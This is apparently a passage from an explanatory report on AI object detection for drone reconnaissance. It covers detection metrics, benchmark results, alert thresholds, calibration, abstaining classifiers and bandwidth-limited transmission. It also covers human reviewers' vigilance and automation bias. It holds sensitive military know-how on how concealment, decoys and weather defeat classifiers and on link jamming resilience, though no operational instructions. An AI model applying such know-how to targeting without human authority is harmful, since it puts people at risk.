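The simplest way to combine two sensors is to point one at what the other has found. Fusion instead merges their measurements into a single record. A radar might supply a vehicle's position and speed, while a thermal camera supplies its outline. The software first has to establish that both are measuring the same vehicle. A camera whose direction is wrong by one milliradian misplaces an object 3 kilometres away by 3 metres, and if the two sensors' clocks differ by half a second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will appear in two places about 7 metres apart. These errors hardly matter on an empty road, but in a convoy the software could attach one truck's outline to another's speed.

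Sensor fusion helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons. If two sensors each miss a fifth of the objects and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only one object in 25. But misses often have a common cause. Thick fog can degrade the images from both a daylight camera and a thermal camera, and a roof hides the vehicle under it from both.

### How engineers score a detector

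A detector's box rarely fits an object exactly, so engineers need a rule for what counts as a correct detection. The usual rule, set out in *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), compares the detector's box with one a person drew. It divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no overlap, and a typical threshold for a correct detection is 0.5.

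Under this rule, the same position error matters much more for small objects. Suppose the detector puts its box three pixels too far right and three too low. If the object is 100 pixels square, the overlap is 0.89 and the box passes easily. If it is 10 pixels square, the overlap is 0.32, and the scorer records both a false alarm and a miss, although a person looking at the screen would probably have found the object anyway. *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) asked people to rate boxes and found that they accepted a poorer fit around smaller objects. *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024) found that such errors affected people's performance on a counting task less when objects were marked with a dot at the centre instead of a box.

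Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that match a real object. If a scene contains 100 trucks and the detector draws 120 boxes, 80 of which match a truck, its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 67 per cent. Simple accuracy has no equivalent here because it also requires a count of correct rejections. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) points out that detection has no such count, because nobody can list all the places where the detector rightly drew nothing.

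Average precision is the mean precision over the whole range of recall that different thresholds produce. Mean average precision, or mAP, averages that result over all classes. Some researchers report mAP at the pass mark of 0.5. Others average it over increasingly strict pass marks from 0.50 to 0.95, which gives a much lower number for the same detector.

mAP summarises a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds and gives every class equal weight, so an mAP of 25 per cent doesn't mean that the detector finds a quarter of the objects. Poor results on a rare class, such as tricycles, can offset good ones on a common class, such as cars. A drone on patrol, however, runs at one threshold, over terrain where the objects sought may be far rarer than in the test pictures.

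### Results from 2023 to 2026

Aircraft are relatively easy to recognise because different types often have distinctive shapes. A NATO study in 2023 reached 82 per cent accuracy on test images across 41 classes of aircraft. Mukherjee, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Classification of Military Aircraft Using Deep Neural Networks*, report an mAP of 76.4 per cent at the 0.5 pass mark and 68.7 per cent over the stricter range. Accuracy measures only the label, while mAP also depends on finding the aircraft and placing the box, so the lower scores do not mean that the newer system is worse. The newer system had difficulty telling similar aircraft apart, as did human observers in a 1975 experiment.

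Street scenes from the air are harder. A common test, VisDrone, uses drone pictures from 14 Chinese cities in which people have marked pedestrians, cars, vans, bicycles and six other classes. According to *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026), 68 per cent of the objects cover less area than a 32-by-32-pixel square. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) cites a compact detector with an mAP of 24.6 per cent over the stricter range of pass marks.

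Higher scores than that figure are possible, because designers of compact detectors give up some accuracy to fit them onto a drone. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026) compared several small networks on VisDrone. The more accurate ones were two to three times as large and needed correspondingly more computing. Adding a finer grid to a small network raised its score on small objects by 31 per cent over its previous level, which is consistent with the explanation that coarse grids lose small objects. The study attributes the low scores to crowding, objects hiding one another, the limited size of the networks and strict scoring.

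Broader classes and more lenient scoring produce higher scores. Microsoft's *FMV Grounding* is a detector for drone video and other overhead imagery with only six classes: person, vehicle, bike, aircraft, ship and maritime object. On the company's own test set it reached an mAP of 71.55 per cent at the 0.5 pass mark, with an average recall of 83.43 per cent, so roughly one object in six had no matching box. On a public set of ships near Singapore its average precision was 97.86 per cent. A buyer who saw only the Singapore result would greatly overestimate the detector's performance on mixed imagery. The detector takes about a fifth of a second per image on one older graphics processor, so working on one image at a time it could examine about one frame in six of ordinary drone video.

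Vision-language detectors are designed to work without a fixed list of object classes. Developers train them on images paired with text so that a user can type a phrase such as "overturned vehicle" and get boxes around whatever matches. A detector that accepts text may still be limited to a fixed list. Microsoft's detector takes typed prompts but, according to the *fmv-grounding-detection* model card, ignores any class outside its six.

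In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five open-vocabulary detectors without training them on aerial images. The test set, LAE-80C, has 3,592 drone and satellite images and 80 classes. The best detector found 25 per cent of the objects, and 31 per cent of the boxes it drew were correct. When Tsourveloudis put "Aerial view of" before each class name, 93 per cent of another detector's boxes were correct, but it found only 2 per cent of the objects.

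The same detector did even worse when it had to consider all 80 names at once, scoring 0.5 per cent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The score rose to 7.4 per cent when Tsourveloudis supplied only the names of classes present in each image, about three on average, and ran the detector separately for each one. Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between similar names is the main obstacle. Such confusion explains part of the failure, but even with the right names the detector missed 96 per cent of the objects. An analyst searching new territory also wouldn't know which names to supply.

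Training detectors on aerial pictures helps a great deal. In *Open-Text Aerial Detection*, Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called OTA-Det on such pictures and compared it with LAE-DINO, an earlier aerial detector.

| Test set and measure | LAE-DINO (2025) | OTA-Det (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| DIOR, average precision at the 0.5 pass mark | 85.5% | 93.1% |
| DOTA-v2.0, mAP | 46.8% | 52.0% |
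| LAE-80C, mAP | 20.2% | 31.0% |

The gains are large for a single year, and the biggest is on the hardest set. But a correct box is weak evidence that the detector used the analyst's whole description. Given "a green taxi on the left", it may find the taxi without connecting it to "green". Wei and colleagues tested for this by comparing versions of their detector with and without special training on attributes. Both found the right object about 55 per cent of the time. Under a stricter test, which also required a close match to the individual attributes, the version with the training succeeded 22 per cent of the time and the version without it less than 1 per cent.

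General-purpose AI models that handle both text and images can locate objects. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) reported that two such models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL, did worse at this than a specialised detector. Both models have since had successors, so this early 2025 result does not establish a limit on the approach.

### Why labels go wrong

Objects that appear small in the image cause problems at every stage, from the sensor to the overlap test. Flying lower or zooming in gives the detector more detail but covers less ground.

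Weather and temperature affect how an object appears in an image even when its size stays the same. Haze reduces contrast, and sunlight scattered by the air can wash out what remains. In a thermal-imaging example from Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, the operator has to turn up the camera's sensitivity to see a tank that has cooled after a drive, and this also amplifies the noise. Sjaardema and colleagues found no model that predicted detection accurately in all kinds of bad weather. Predictions can be too low as well as too high. In 1973, US Navy pilots over the Mediterranean spotted ships at greater distances than the Air Force had calculated they could.

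Unfamiliar terrain is harder to plan for because its effects can be surprising. In a 1970 experiment, about 20 per cent more observers found vehicles among foliage than on sand, although most people would expect foliage to hide them. A detector trained on pictures from 14 Chinese cities is poorly prepared for desert or pine forest. In Tsourveloudis's tests, the F1 score fell from 0.53 on DIOR, whose images mostly show a few prominent objects, to 0.12 on FAIR1M, which is more crowded and requires finer distinctions. The two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the drop to scenery alone, but it is a good reason not to assume that results from one place will hold in another.

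Concealment removes evidence that a classifier needs, as when only a corner of a vehicle is visible under trees. Armed forces also hide equipment and use decoys on purpose, and a classifier can mistake a convincing decoy for the real object. Ordinary benchmarks contain mostly traffic, buildings and ships that nobody was trying to disguise, so a high score on them gives little assurance that a classifier will work against an opponent who expects automated classification.

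If an object's type was absent from training, a detector may ignore the object, or a classifier may assign the nearest label it has, as happened with the whaling boat. The low scores gave warning in that case, but mistakes can also receive high scores. When Wei and colleagues left out one part of their training method, the detector produced many false alarms with high confidence scores. Raising the threshold would suppress a low-scoring mistake like "training ship" at 28 per cent, but high-scoring mistakes would still reach the reviewer.

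## Choosing what to flag and sending it over a limited link

A detector can draw thousands of boxes in an hour, most of them with low scores. The software therefore needs a rule for which boxes to show a reviewer. If the radio link is slow, it also needs a rule for which pictures to send from the drone.

### Thresholds, rankings and watch rules

The simplest rule is to flag everything that scores above a threshold. The number of flags then depends on the scene, and may range from none over an empty sea to hundreds an hour over a busy port.

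Ranking fixes the number of flags instead. The software sorts the boxes by score and sends, for example, the top 20 each hour. This protects the reviewer from too many alerts, but in a busy hour the reviewer doesn't see the 21st box even if its score is high, and in a quiet hour the reviewer gets 20 weak candidates.

Watch rules flag objects by where they are or how they move. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe two kinds for guarding a military camp. One flags anything that enters a restricted zone. The other, based on the "pattern of life", models the usual directions and speeds of traffic and flags departures from them. The zone rule works on any object the software detects, even one it cannot classify. The pattern rule needs a good record of normal traffic, and the unusual movement it flags is often innocent, such as a farmer avoiding a flooded road.

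Operators can combine these rules. A patrol drone might flag every possible boat that scores above 0.3 in the approach to a harbour, where a miss matters most, and only those that score above 0.7 elsewhere.

### Twenty objects among 10,000

Suppose the software examines 10,000 candidate objects on a flight, and 20 of them are of the kind sought. The base rate is 0.2 per cent. The table compares two thresholds for the same detector. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other 9,980 objects that the detector flags.

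| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correct flags | 18 | 15 |
| False flags | about 100 | about 10 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 60% |
| Sought objects never shown to anyone | 2 | 5 |

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but it applies to almost 10,000 objects, while the 90 per cent recall applies to only 20. The general formula is:

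precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

At a minute per flag, the reviewer needs about two hours with the lower threshold and 25 minutes with the higher one. This limits how many drones one reviewer can serve. The lower threshold finds three more objects but adds about 90 false flags, or 30 for each extra object. That may be worthwhile for missile launchers but not for ordinary trucks.

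Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the detector stays the same. If 200 of the 10,000 objects were of the kind sought, the lower threshold would give 180 correct flags and about 98 false ones, a precision of 65 per cent. If none were, every flag would be false. An exercise with many military vehicles in a small area can therefore make a detector look much more precise than it will be on a quiet patrol.

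### Why unflagged objects are the hardest to recover

A reviewer can reject a false flag by looking at its picture, but gets no picture of a missed object. With the higher threshold, the five missed objects are among 9,975 rejected candidates, so a person would have to check about 2,000 of them for each object found. This assumes that the detector drew a low-scoring box around every missed object. If it drew no box around an object, somebody has to search the footage.

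A detector also does not help the reviewer decide where to search. It scores its own boxes but gives no probability that the rest of the picture is empty, as Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*. They instead estimate how densely objects are likely to lie across each part of the image. Adding up the density over an area gives the expected number of objects there, m, and the probability that the area is empty is e^−m. A field with m = 0.05 has a 95 per cent chance of being empty. At m = 0.7, the chance is about 50 per cent, and a reviewer with a spare minute should probably look there.

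Riedlinger and colleagues tested this on street scenes, indoor robot footage and drone images, and found that the probabilities for image regions were well calibrated. But the estimates still come from training images, so this method, too, could miss an object unlike anything in them.

### When a score can be read as a probability

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of 100 labels with a score of 70 per cent, about 70 should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. A detector that gives every box a score of 30 per cent and is right 30 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between boxes.

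Classifier scores often look like probabilities without being calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that a classifier's last step commonly exponentiates raw numbers and divides each result by their sum. The resulting scores lie between zero and one and add up to one, but this doesn't ensure that classifications scored 0.7 are right seven times in ten. Because the scores must add up to one, they are also split entirely among the classes the classifier knows, even if the object belongs to none of them.

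Engineers can correct the scores by checking them against labelled pictures. In *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*, Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026) sorted a detector's boxes into groups by score and size, then counted how many in each group were real objects. They estimated the chance that a box in a group was real by dividing the number of real objects plus one by the number of boxes plus five. Three real objects among 12 boxes give 4 ÷ 17, or 24 per cent. The added numbers prevent extreme estimates for groups with very few boxes.

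Such a table is reliable only in conditions like those in the pictures used to make it. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in unfamiliar settings, wrong detections can get high scores and correct ones low scores, and that the error can vary with the object's class and size. Recalibrating is difficult without labelled pictures from the new setting, which a newly arrived force may not have.

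Bad weather can cause the same trouble. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two studies of driving cameras. In one, researchers chose thresholds using familiar scenes and tested the detector on a different collection, where most of its errors were misses. In the other, recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear air. Recalibration can help a reviewer see that the detector is less reliable, but it doesn't restore detail lost in the fog.

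Changing the detection software can also make an old threshold useless. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) used farm images to test detectors that respond to typed descriptions. A threshold of 0.5 would have kept most detections from one model, SAM3, and removed nearly all those from two others, OWLv2 and YOLO World. The same object could also score 0.78 under one description and 0.15 under another, so an operator who rewords a search mid-flight may change the number of misses without changing the threshold.

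### Letting the software abstain

A classifier can abstain from labeling an object and refer it to a person, an idea that *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) traces to the 1970s. Classifiers abstain for two main reasons. Under ambiguity rejection, the classifier abstains when it is likely to make a mistake, for example because two labels have similar scores. Under novelty rejection, it abstains when the object is very different from its training data. A drone needs both because a classifier can give an unfamiliar object a high score.

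*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies a simple way to divide cases between software and people using two thresholds. The software rejects everything below the lower threshold, accepts everything above the upper one and sends the cases in between to a reviewer. If a case has a calibrated score of p, the better automatic choice is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Review therefore prevents the most errors near 0.5, where the automatic choice is wrong about half the time.

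That advice treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. On a patrol where a miss is worse, reviewers should spend more of their time on low-scoring candidates. If scores are calibrated, the expected number of misses is the sum of the rejected candidates' scores. If the software rejects 5,000 candidates that each score 0.1 per cent, it will miss about five real objects, even though each rejection was very likely to be correct.

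In Muric and Minton's simulations of 10,000 cases, the number of real objects found depended much more on the lower threshold than on the upper one. They assumed perfectly calibrated scores and a reviewer who never makes mistakes, so their results are a best case. If a person must check every flag, nothing is accepted automatically, so only the lower threshold matters.

### The whaling boat

A ship classifier from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB abstained when shown a whaling boat. In their January 2025 scenario, an officer on a submarine scans the sea through a periscope camera. The software finds three vessels, matching an earlier sonar scan, and labels two of them civilian. It draws a red box around the third, the whaling boat, and warns that it cannot tell whether the vessel is civilian or military.

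With the real photograph, "training ship" had scored 28 per cent and "patrol boat" 20 per cent. The warning screen in the scenario shows the officer the competing scores and the harm that a mistake in either direction could do to the submarine or to civilians. The officer has to click to continue, and the software logs the click.

The next screen has a heat map for each label, showing that the military score comes from the harpoon and the civilian one from the rigging. A side panel gives the vessel's range, course and speed. It also shows that the vessel is on a collision course if it is a fishing boat, and that the software predicts an attack if it is a warship. The officer recognises the harpoon and orders the submarine to dive out of the boat's way.

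The two leading scores add up to 48 per cent. If the scores for all 20 classes total 100 per cent, the other 18 classes share more than half, and the top two labels don't show whether the classifier leaned towards military or civilian overall. If the training data had no whaling boats, no available label was correct. The top label was civilian, which was right, but for the wrong reason. A picture that showed more of the harpoon might have changed the top label to a military one.

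The software was right to refer the case to the officer, but someone reviewing a drone's images may lack the officer's advantages, such as the full periscope view and enough detail to zoom in. If the boat were only 30 pixels long in the picture, the harpoon would probably be too small to recognise, and the heat map would highlight a blur.

### What a useful flag contains

To correct a label, a reviewer needs evidence that the label doesn't include. A good flag for a small boat near a harbour might contain the following.

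| Part of the flag | Example | Mistake it can help to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A sharp close-up and the frame it came from | The "boat" is a buoy or a patch of glare |
| Context | Position, recent track and nearby vessels | The boat is following a fishing fleet home |
| Alternatives | "Fishing boat" and "patrol boat" have similar scores | The top label was barely ahead |
| Uncertainty | How often labels with this score were right in similar weather | The score looks like a probability but isn't one |
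| Age | When the camera took the picture, as well as when the flag arrived | The boat has since turned away |

*Method of UAV Inspection of Photovoltaic Modules* (2025) describes a civilian drone that inspects solar panels. Its software merges repeated detections of the same defect into one record, with coordinates and links to pictures that a person can check. Sending these records reduces the traffic from megabytes per second to kilobytes per alert. A military drone could use the same method, but if the pictures were stored on the drone, a reviewer could open them only while it was connected.

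### Why drones process images on board

CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* gives three reasons to analyse data on the device that collects it. The device can respond at once, it needs less bandwidth, and it depends less on networks that an enemy may disrupt.

A radio link that carries 100 kilobits a second is too slow for detailed live video. One picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, compressed to 0.2 bits per pixel, takes up about 52 kilobytes and needs about four seconds to send. Video compression uses less data than sending separate stills, because successive frames are similar, but detailed live video would still need more than this link can carry.

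Transmitting can also reveal the drone. BAE Systems' *The value of autonomous ISR* (2025) proposes a border patrol system that transmits as little as possible. Drones recognise people, vehicles and materials on board. They broadcast only when they detect something, when a control station requests it, or on a schedule to confirm they are still flying. The control station normally only receives. Crews collect the remaining data and issue new instructions when each drone returns to refuel. Operators can therefore review alerts during the flight and carry out a fuller review afterwards.

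BAE Systems expects the arrangement to be partly immune to jamming and other electronic attack, except during alerts and direct control. That is plausible, because jamming the link does little harm when the drone isn't using it, but the link matters most during an alert. Long silences also make it harder to notice a lost drone. If drones report every 30 minutes that they are still operating, the station may receive no sign for almost that long that one has stopped searching.

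Blakeney (2025) argues that reconnaissance is no longer viable against an equally capable opponent if it relies on undisputed use of radio frequencies and on analysts far behind the front. This is a strong reason to do some processing onboard, but a weaker reason to send only labels, because most links are sometimes available and may carry a few good pictures.

### Choosing pictures for a slow link

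Qi and colleagues measured what happens when a threshold decides which parts of an image a drone sends. They ran the same detector twice on 1,610 images from the VisDrone test set, first to pick the regions to send and then to search the received images. At a standard threshold of 0.25 and about 0.2 bits per pixel, 41.5 per cent of all tiny objects (those smaller in area than a 16-by-16-pixel square) were lost because the sender never transmitted their part of the image. This was more than the combined losses from compression and from the detector's misses at the receiving end.

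Compressing and sending the whole frame at a similar data rate also worked poorly, cutting average precision for tiny objects from 8.72 to 4.58 per cent. Lowering the threshold for selecting regions to 0.02 left out fewer objects, but used more data and lost more objects to compression.

Their alternative determines whether to send each region by subtracting a penalty per byte from the region's value, which is the sum of the calibrated probabilities of the objects in it. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per thousand bytes. A faint shape with a 30 per cent chance of being a real motorcycle takes up 1,000 bytes, so its net value is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the drone sends it in high quality. An obvious truck at 90 per cent takes up 12,000 bytes in high quality, so its net value is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. In low quality, the truck takes up only 5,000 bytes and the method counts 60 per cent of its value. Its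 net value is then 0.54 − 0.5 = 0.04, so the drone sends it in low quality.

This method needed 42.4 per cent fewer bits than a carefully tuned threshold to reach the same accuracy on tiny objects. Across objects of all sizes it needed 25.4 per cent more, because it dropped large regions first at low data rates. It is therefore well suited to finding motorcycles but not trucks. On a second set of drone images, UAVDT, the gain was not statistically significant when the sending detector came from VisDrone.

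The method cannot assign value to objects that the detector missed when it first searched the image. In one failure, it dropped a region containing dozens of tiny objects because the detector had found only a few of them, with probabilities that added up to less than one. The received image showed only flat grey in that region.

A drone can avoid these blank areas by sending a rough view of everything. *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (2026) proposes sending continuous low-quality video with occasional sharp stills of selected objects. The software favors objects that are uncertain, small or new, weighs how many bits each still would need, and stays within a running limit. In the study's pilot test, the stills kept much more of a vehicle's structure than the compressed video did.

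Qi and colleagues tried a related idea, a quarter-resolution copy of the whole frame beneath the selected regions, and found that it used more bits than it saved. However, they judged it by how well a detector performed. A person might notice smoke or an unexpected convoy in the low-resolution copy even if no detector was set up to find them, so the copy is probably worth sending when the link has room.

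### What the system logs when the link fails

A system that loses its link has to store its results until it can send them. Scaleout, a Swedish company founded by Uppsala University researchers in 2018, has demonstrated this for reconnaissance with the Swedish Air Force. NATO's innovation accelerator selected the company in February 2025 with its project Federated Aerial Intelligence for Recon, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025). "Federated" means that several sites train a model on their own pictures and share the changes to the model, so the pictures can stay where they are.

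Scaleout described the demonstration in a company post on 30 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* summarises the post alongside a separate demonstration in which a drone attacked a target. The reconnaissance test used two ground computers, ALPHA and BRAVO, under a cloud-based control system. ALPHA was at an air base with a stable connection, while BRAVO was in a laboratory in Uppsala, where the team degraded its connection and then cut it.

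BRAVO continued to analyse images at the full frame rate and to pick out pictures useful for later training. It logged its detections locally. When the connection returned, it sent the backlog in this order:

1. A heartbeat, the short signal that a computer is working
2. Critical alerts
3. Signs of drift, meaning that incoming data has begun to differ from what the model expects
4. Updates to the model
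5. Telemetry, the routine record of how the system has been running

Sending alerts before routine records makes sense, but sending drift warnings after alerts has a drawback. If fog made the detector unreliable during the outage, a reviewer could open a dozen alerts before receiving the warning about them. Attaching the drift warning to each affected alert would solve this and add only a few bytes.

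The demonstration is evidence that the software can recover from a lost connection and catch up. It is weaker evidence about reconnaissance from a drone in flight, because the computer that lost its connection was in a laboratory. Tom's Hardware reports no detection rate and does not say how old the alerts were when they arrived. Scaleout's brochure *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026) says the firm has also tested its ground computer in live exercises with real drone feeds, but gives no results.

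Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, explains the design in the TechRadar interview *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. A disconnected computer keeps using its last approved model and stores detections until the link returns. A disconnected drone follows an instruction that people approved in advance, such as continuing a limited task, holding its position, returning or landing. It can no longer receive new orders or information from elsewhere, or coordinate with other drones. Hellander distinguishes operating without a connection from operating without human authority, which he calls a policy, legal and ethical decision.

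According to the brochure, a drone that loses its signal mid-mission "continues learning" and merges its updates later. In the interview, however, Hellander says that small drones typically only run a model in flight, while retraining and approval happen on the ground, and that uncontrolled retraining during a mission creates serious assurance problems. Hellander's design is safer because if the model changed during an outage, two identical scores from the same flight could mean different things, and nobody would have tested the later version. In either case, the log should record which version produced each label, as Scaleout says its system does.

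### How delay makes a label stale

A flag describes what the camera saw when it took the picture, and some of that information goes out of date faster than the rest. A truck's classification will still be correct the next day, but its reported position may be wrong within seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, it can travel 0.8 kilometres in one minute and 8.3 in ten. If its direction is unknown, the area it could have reached grows with the square of the delay, from about 2 square kilometres after one minute to about 220 after ten.

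Someone who goes back to the reported place may also find a different truck. With a continuous track, a reviewer could check whether it is the same one. After a gap in the track, the reviewer has to judge by appearance, and many trucks look alike. Labels for behaviour, such as "running" or "digging", go out of date even sooner, because the person may have stopped before the flag arrived.

Each flag should therefore show the time the picture was taken. This is especially important with a backlog, when 40 flags that arrive in the same minute may cover three hours of flight. If the display sorts them by arrival, an old sighting can look new. If the link is working, the reviewer can ask the drone for a second look. Otherwise, the reviewer has to treat the flag as evidence only of what was there when the picture was taken.

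HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe another invented scenario. A ground-based system detects an enemy armoured vehicle, which then stops near a school. Later the system detects movement around the vehicle but is too far away to classify it, so it recommends sending a drone, which finds wounded soldiers. The label "armoured vehicle" is correct throughout, but an officer who received only the first alert would not know about the school or the wounded.

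## How people perform when they review alerts instead of watching

The fair comparison for alert-driven review is a tired person watching a mostly empty picture, because real watchers fall well short of watching every frame and missing nothing. Many soldiers still work this way. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes soldiers searching small drones' video by eye for long periods, and engineers adding software to detect threats for them.

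### How well people watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on radar patrol over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his "Clock Test", people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the book *Workload Transition*, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later experiments with many other displays, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

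Much of this decline comes from people growing more cautious. As they learn how rare the signals are, they want stronger evidence before reporting one, so their false alarms fall along with their correct reports. Their ability to tell a signal from its background drops mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events. People also do worse when signals are infrequent or could appear anywhere on the display, and both are true of a patrol over empty sea.

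People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they can search for as long as they like. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in which people looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Each picture stayed up until the person answered, but people who rarely found a tool gave up sooner.

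Laboratory tasks may exaggerate how much detection declines over time. Some 1960s experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) cites two drone simulations. Detection of threat warnings declined within about half an hour in one, but the decline disappeared in the other, where participants could act on what they detected. Real crews also talk, take breaks and move the camera. Even so, there is little reason to expect high recall from someone who watches an empty picture for hours.

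### What a reviewer loses between alerts

Alerts reduce the rare-target problem by removing most of the empty pictures. In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 candidates, or one in 500, were sought objects, but about one flag in seven was real even at the lower threshold. The reviewer therefore finds sought objects fairly often, though only among those the software flagged.

A reviewer also joins after events have begun. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a civilian version of the task, in which several drones search a river for someone in the water. When a drone detects a person with enough confidence, it raises an alert and starts tracking. The drone commander looks at the picture and confirms the sighting, and an incident commander sends a boat. The drone commander then recalls the other drones,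 so wrongly confirming a floating log would end the search.

To judge the alert properly, the commander has to work out where the drone is looking, what surrounds the object and what happened just before. Researchers call this situational awareness and divide it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. An alert can provide the first level almost at once, but the other two usually take longer because the commander has to reconstruct the scene from a recording or a second look.

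Reviewing alerts is harder when several arrive at once. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), students on a drone-software course reviewed screen recordings of simulated missions with several drones. The display explained each drone's actions, and in some scenes the explanation was wrong. One drone, for example, mistook a ball for a person and followed it. When several events happened together, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or check all of them. These were early reactions to a prototype, so the figure is weak evidence of how a trained crew with a better display would perform. But in an earlier study for the same project, firefighters said that once they detected a victim, they wanted to give that victim all their attention, which would leave nobody supervising the other drones.

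### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the software raised no alert (an error of omission). Researchers similarly divide dependence on alerts into compliance, which means responding when an alert comes, and reliance, which means continuing other work when none does. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

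*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. The 32 student participants used a joystick to follow a moving target while checking a gauge that required mental arithmetic. One group had no help with the gauge, and another had perfect spoken alerts. A third group's alerts caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's alerts missed 32 of the 40 failures but raised no false alarms. Participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

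The researchers used a score called d′, which is zero for guessing, to measure how well people distinguished failures from normal readings. It was 3.03 without help, 3.20 with perfect alerts, 2.61 with alerts that often missed failures and 2.04 with alerts that often gave false alarms. The false-alarm group did significantly worse than the group with no help. It also followed the target less accurately than the perfect-alert group while the alert was silent, which suggests its members no longer trusted silence to mean that readings were normal.

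The group whose software often missed failures still caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed, because the gauge was always on the screen. The finding that false alarms do more harm than misses therefore applies much better to cued watching than to alert-driven review.

Even when the raw information is available, results differ between tasks. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes towards the aircraft's gauges and away from their other work. Dixon and colleagues also cite a drone simulation with an unreliable aid for finding targets, in which false alarms disrupted other tasks at least as much as misses did. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts, found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and performance on a second task, and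 concluded that it was miss-prone systems that harmed performance.

In the gauge experiment, 40 of the 72 alerts the false-alarm group received were correct, a precision of 56 per cent. The lower threshold in the earlier drone example gives a precision of about 15 per cent. Reviewers could easily distrust the alerts more at that level, although a reviewer who expects mostly false alerts and has no other task may tolerate them better than the students did.

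### How reliable an aid must be

Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies in 2007 and found, as Wohleber summarises the result, that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable was worse than none. Later findings are broadly consistent with this. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60, 85 and 96 per cent reliable, and found that the 85 and 96 per cent aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise.

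Writing 70 per cent reliability into a drone contract would be a mistake, because reliability in such experiments is usually the share of all the aid's decisions that are correct, and signals are often common (half the trials in the gauge experiment contained a failure). If only 20 of 10,000 objects are of the kind sought, software that never flags anything is 99.8 per cent reliable by that measure. A useful requirement would specify recall and precision separately, at a realistic base rate.

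People can also use a good aid too little or rely on it too much. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people received a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of certainty from a fairly sensitive aid (d′ = 3). Their performance was close to what the researchers' least efficient models of combining two opinions predicted, mainly because they used the aid too little. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors from over-reliance (automation bias) with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

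### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military identification task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. Participants first answered on their own, and in most rounds they then saw a recommendation described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The algorithm or analyst was said to be either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

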